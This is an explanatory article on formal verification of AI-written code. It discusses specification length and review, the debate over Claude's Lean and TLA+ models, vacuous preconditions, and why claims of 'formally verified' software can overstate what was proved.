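People can make that comparison only by reading the specification, so its length matters. The complete contract for `Max` has three lines, and nobody needs to read the loop invariants, because the verifier checks them. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines, compared with 33 for the code and 94 for the proof. A reviewer can skip the proof but still has to read a specification nearly as long as the code.

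Xie and colleagues found preconditions easy to review by hand but postconditions hard to judge by inspection alone. In the smaller of DafnyCert's collections, people had labelled the specifications of 218 methods, and the tool showed that 19 of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Examples can make such mistakes easier to see. A reviewer might overlook what is missing from `result >= 0` but would notice that the contract allows the answer 0 for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463.

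### The dispute over what "formally verified" means

In autumn 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, described using Claude Opus 5.5 to model the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Claude wrote the models in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events). Some people concluded that verification now took only a prompt. Others replied that nobody knew what such proofs verified.

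In *The proof is in the spec*, a post by the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree that the bugs were real and the method is valuable. Describing a program formally forces both people and models to state their assumptions. But they argue that finding bugs this way does not show that the remaining code is correct.

Proving a program correct depends on the specification much more than finding bugs does. When a model misreads the code and files a false bug report, a developer can run the code and reject the report. But if the model misreads the code and proves its own version correct, no failure exposes the mistake, and the developer may trust a program that nobody has verified.

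Tolmach and Klaus describe one such misreading, in which researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original paper on the underlying method. This specification passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading language models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

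The theorem can be wrong too. In another of their examples, a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true and the false claim becomes provable. A program specification has the same flaw when no input satisfies its precondition.

One remedy for a mismatch between model and code is to translate the code with a conventional tool, so that fixing one translation rule corrects the translation of every program that uses it. Running the program and its formal model on the same inputs also catches some errors. Serbanuta and colleagues did both, and their Lean translations gave the same output as the Rust programs on all 19,555 test cases.

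Supporters of verification argue that people can check a specification more easily than code, and Kleppmann expected this checking to become developers' main task. The proofs need little human attention. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, told Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that two of the programs that can recheck a Lean proof are now verified themselves. But no proof checker can help people decide whether the theorem is the right one.

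Keles thinks most of the difficulty now lies in whether the specification says what was wanted. A person can confirm a bug report by checking the one case it describes, but a proof covers every case, and a mistake in any definition it relies on can undermine the result. Even proofs about machine code rely on models of the processor and operating system.

Keles also argues that "formally verified" used to mean more because the work was hard. When researchers called CompCert or seL4 verified, their reputations depended on having proved something substantial, other experts reviewed the work, and people built further systems on it. Both still had bugs. Agents can now produce verified software far faster than experts can review it. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved and everything the proof assumes, instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles credits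 the announcements of Anthropic's crash proofs and DeepMind's Signal proofs with stating such limits.

The results from the Dafny pipeline support this proposal. "99.1% verified" was accurate, but a reader would probably have taken it to mean that Dafny had proved the programs' answers correct. Dafny could not have done this for at least 94.7% of the accepted programs, because they had no postcondition that was sufficient for such a proof.

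Some requirements may never have a complete specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, and says that seat design has guidelines and preferences but no formula. Fedorin (2026) adds in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification serves its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so a better programming language cannot settle the question. Even for `average`, someone has to decide how the function should handle an empty list before anyone can prove it correct.
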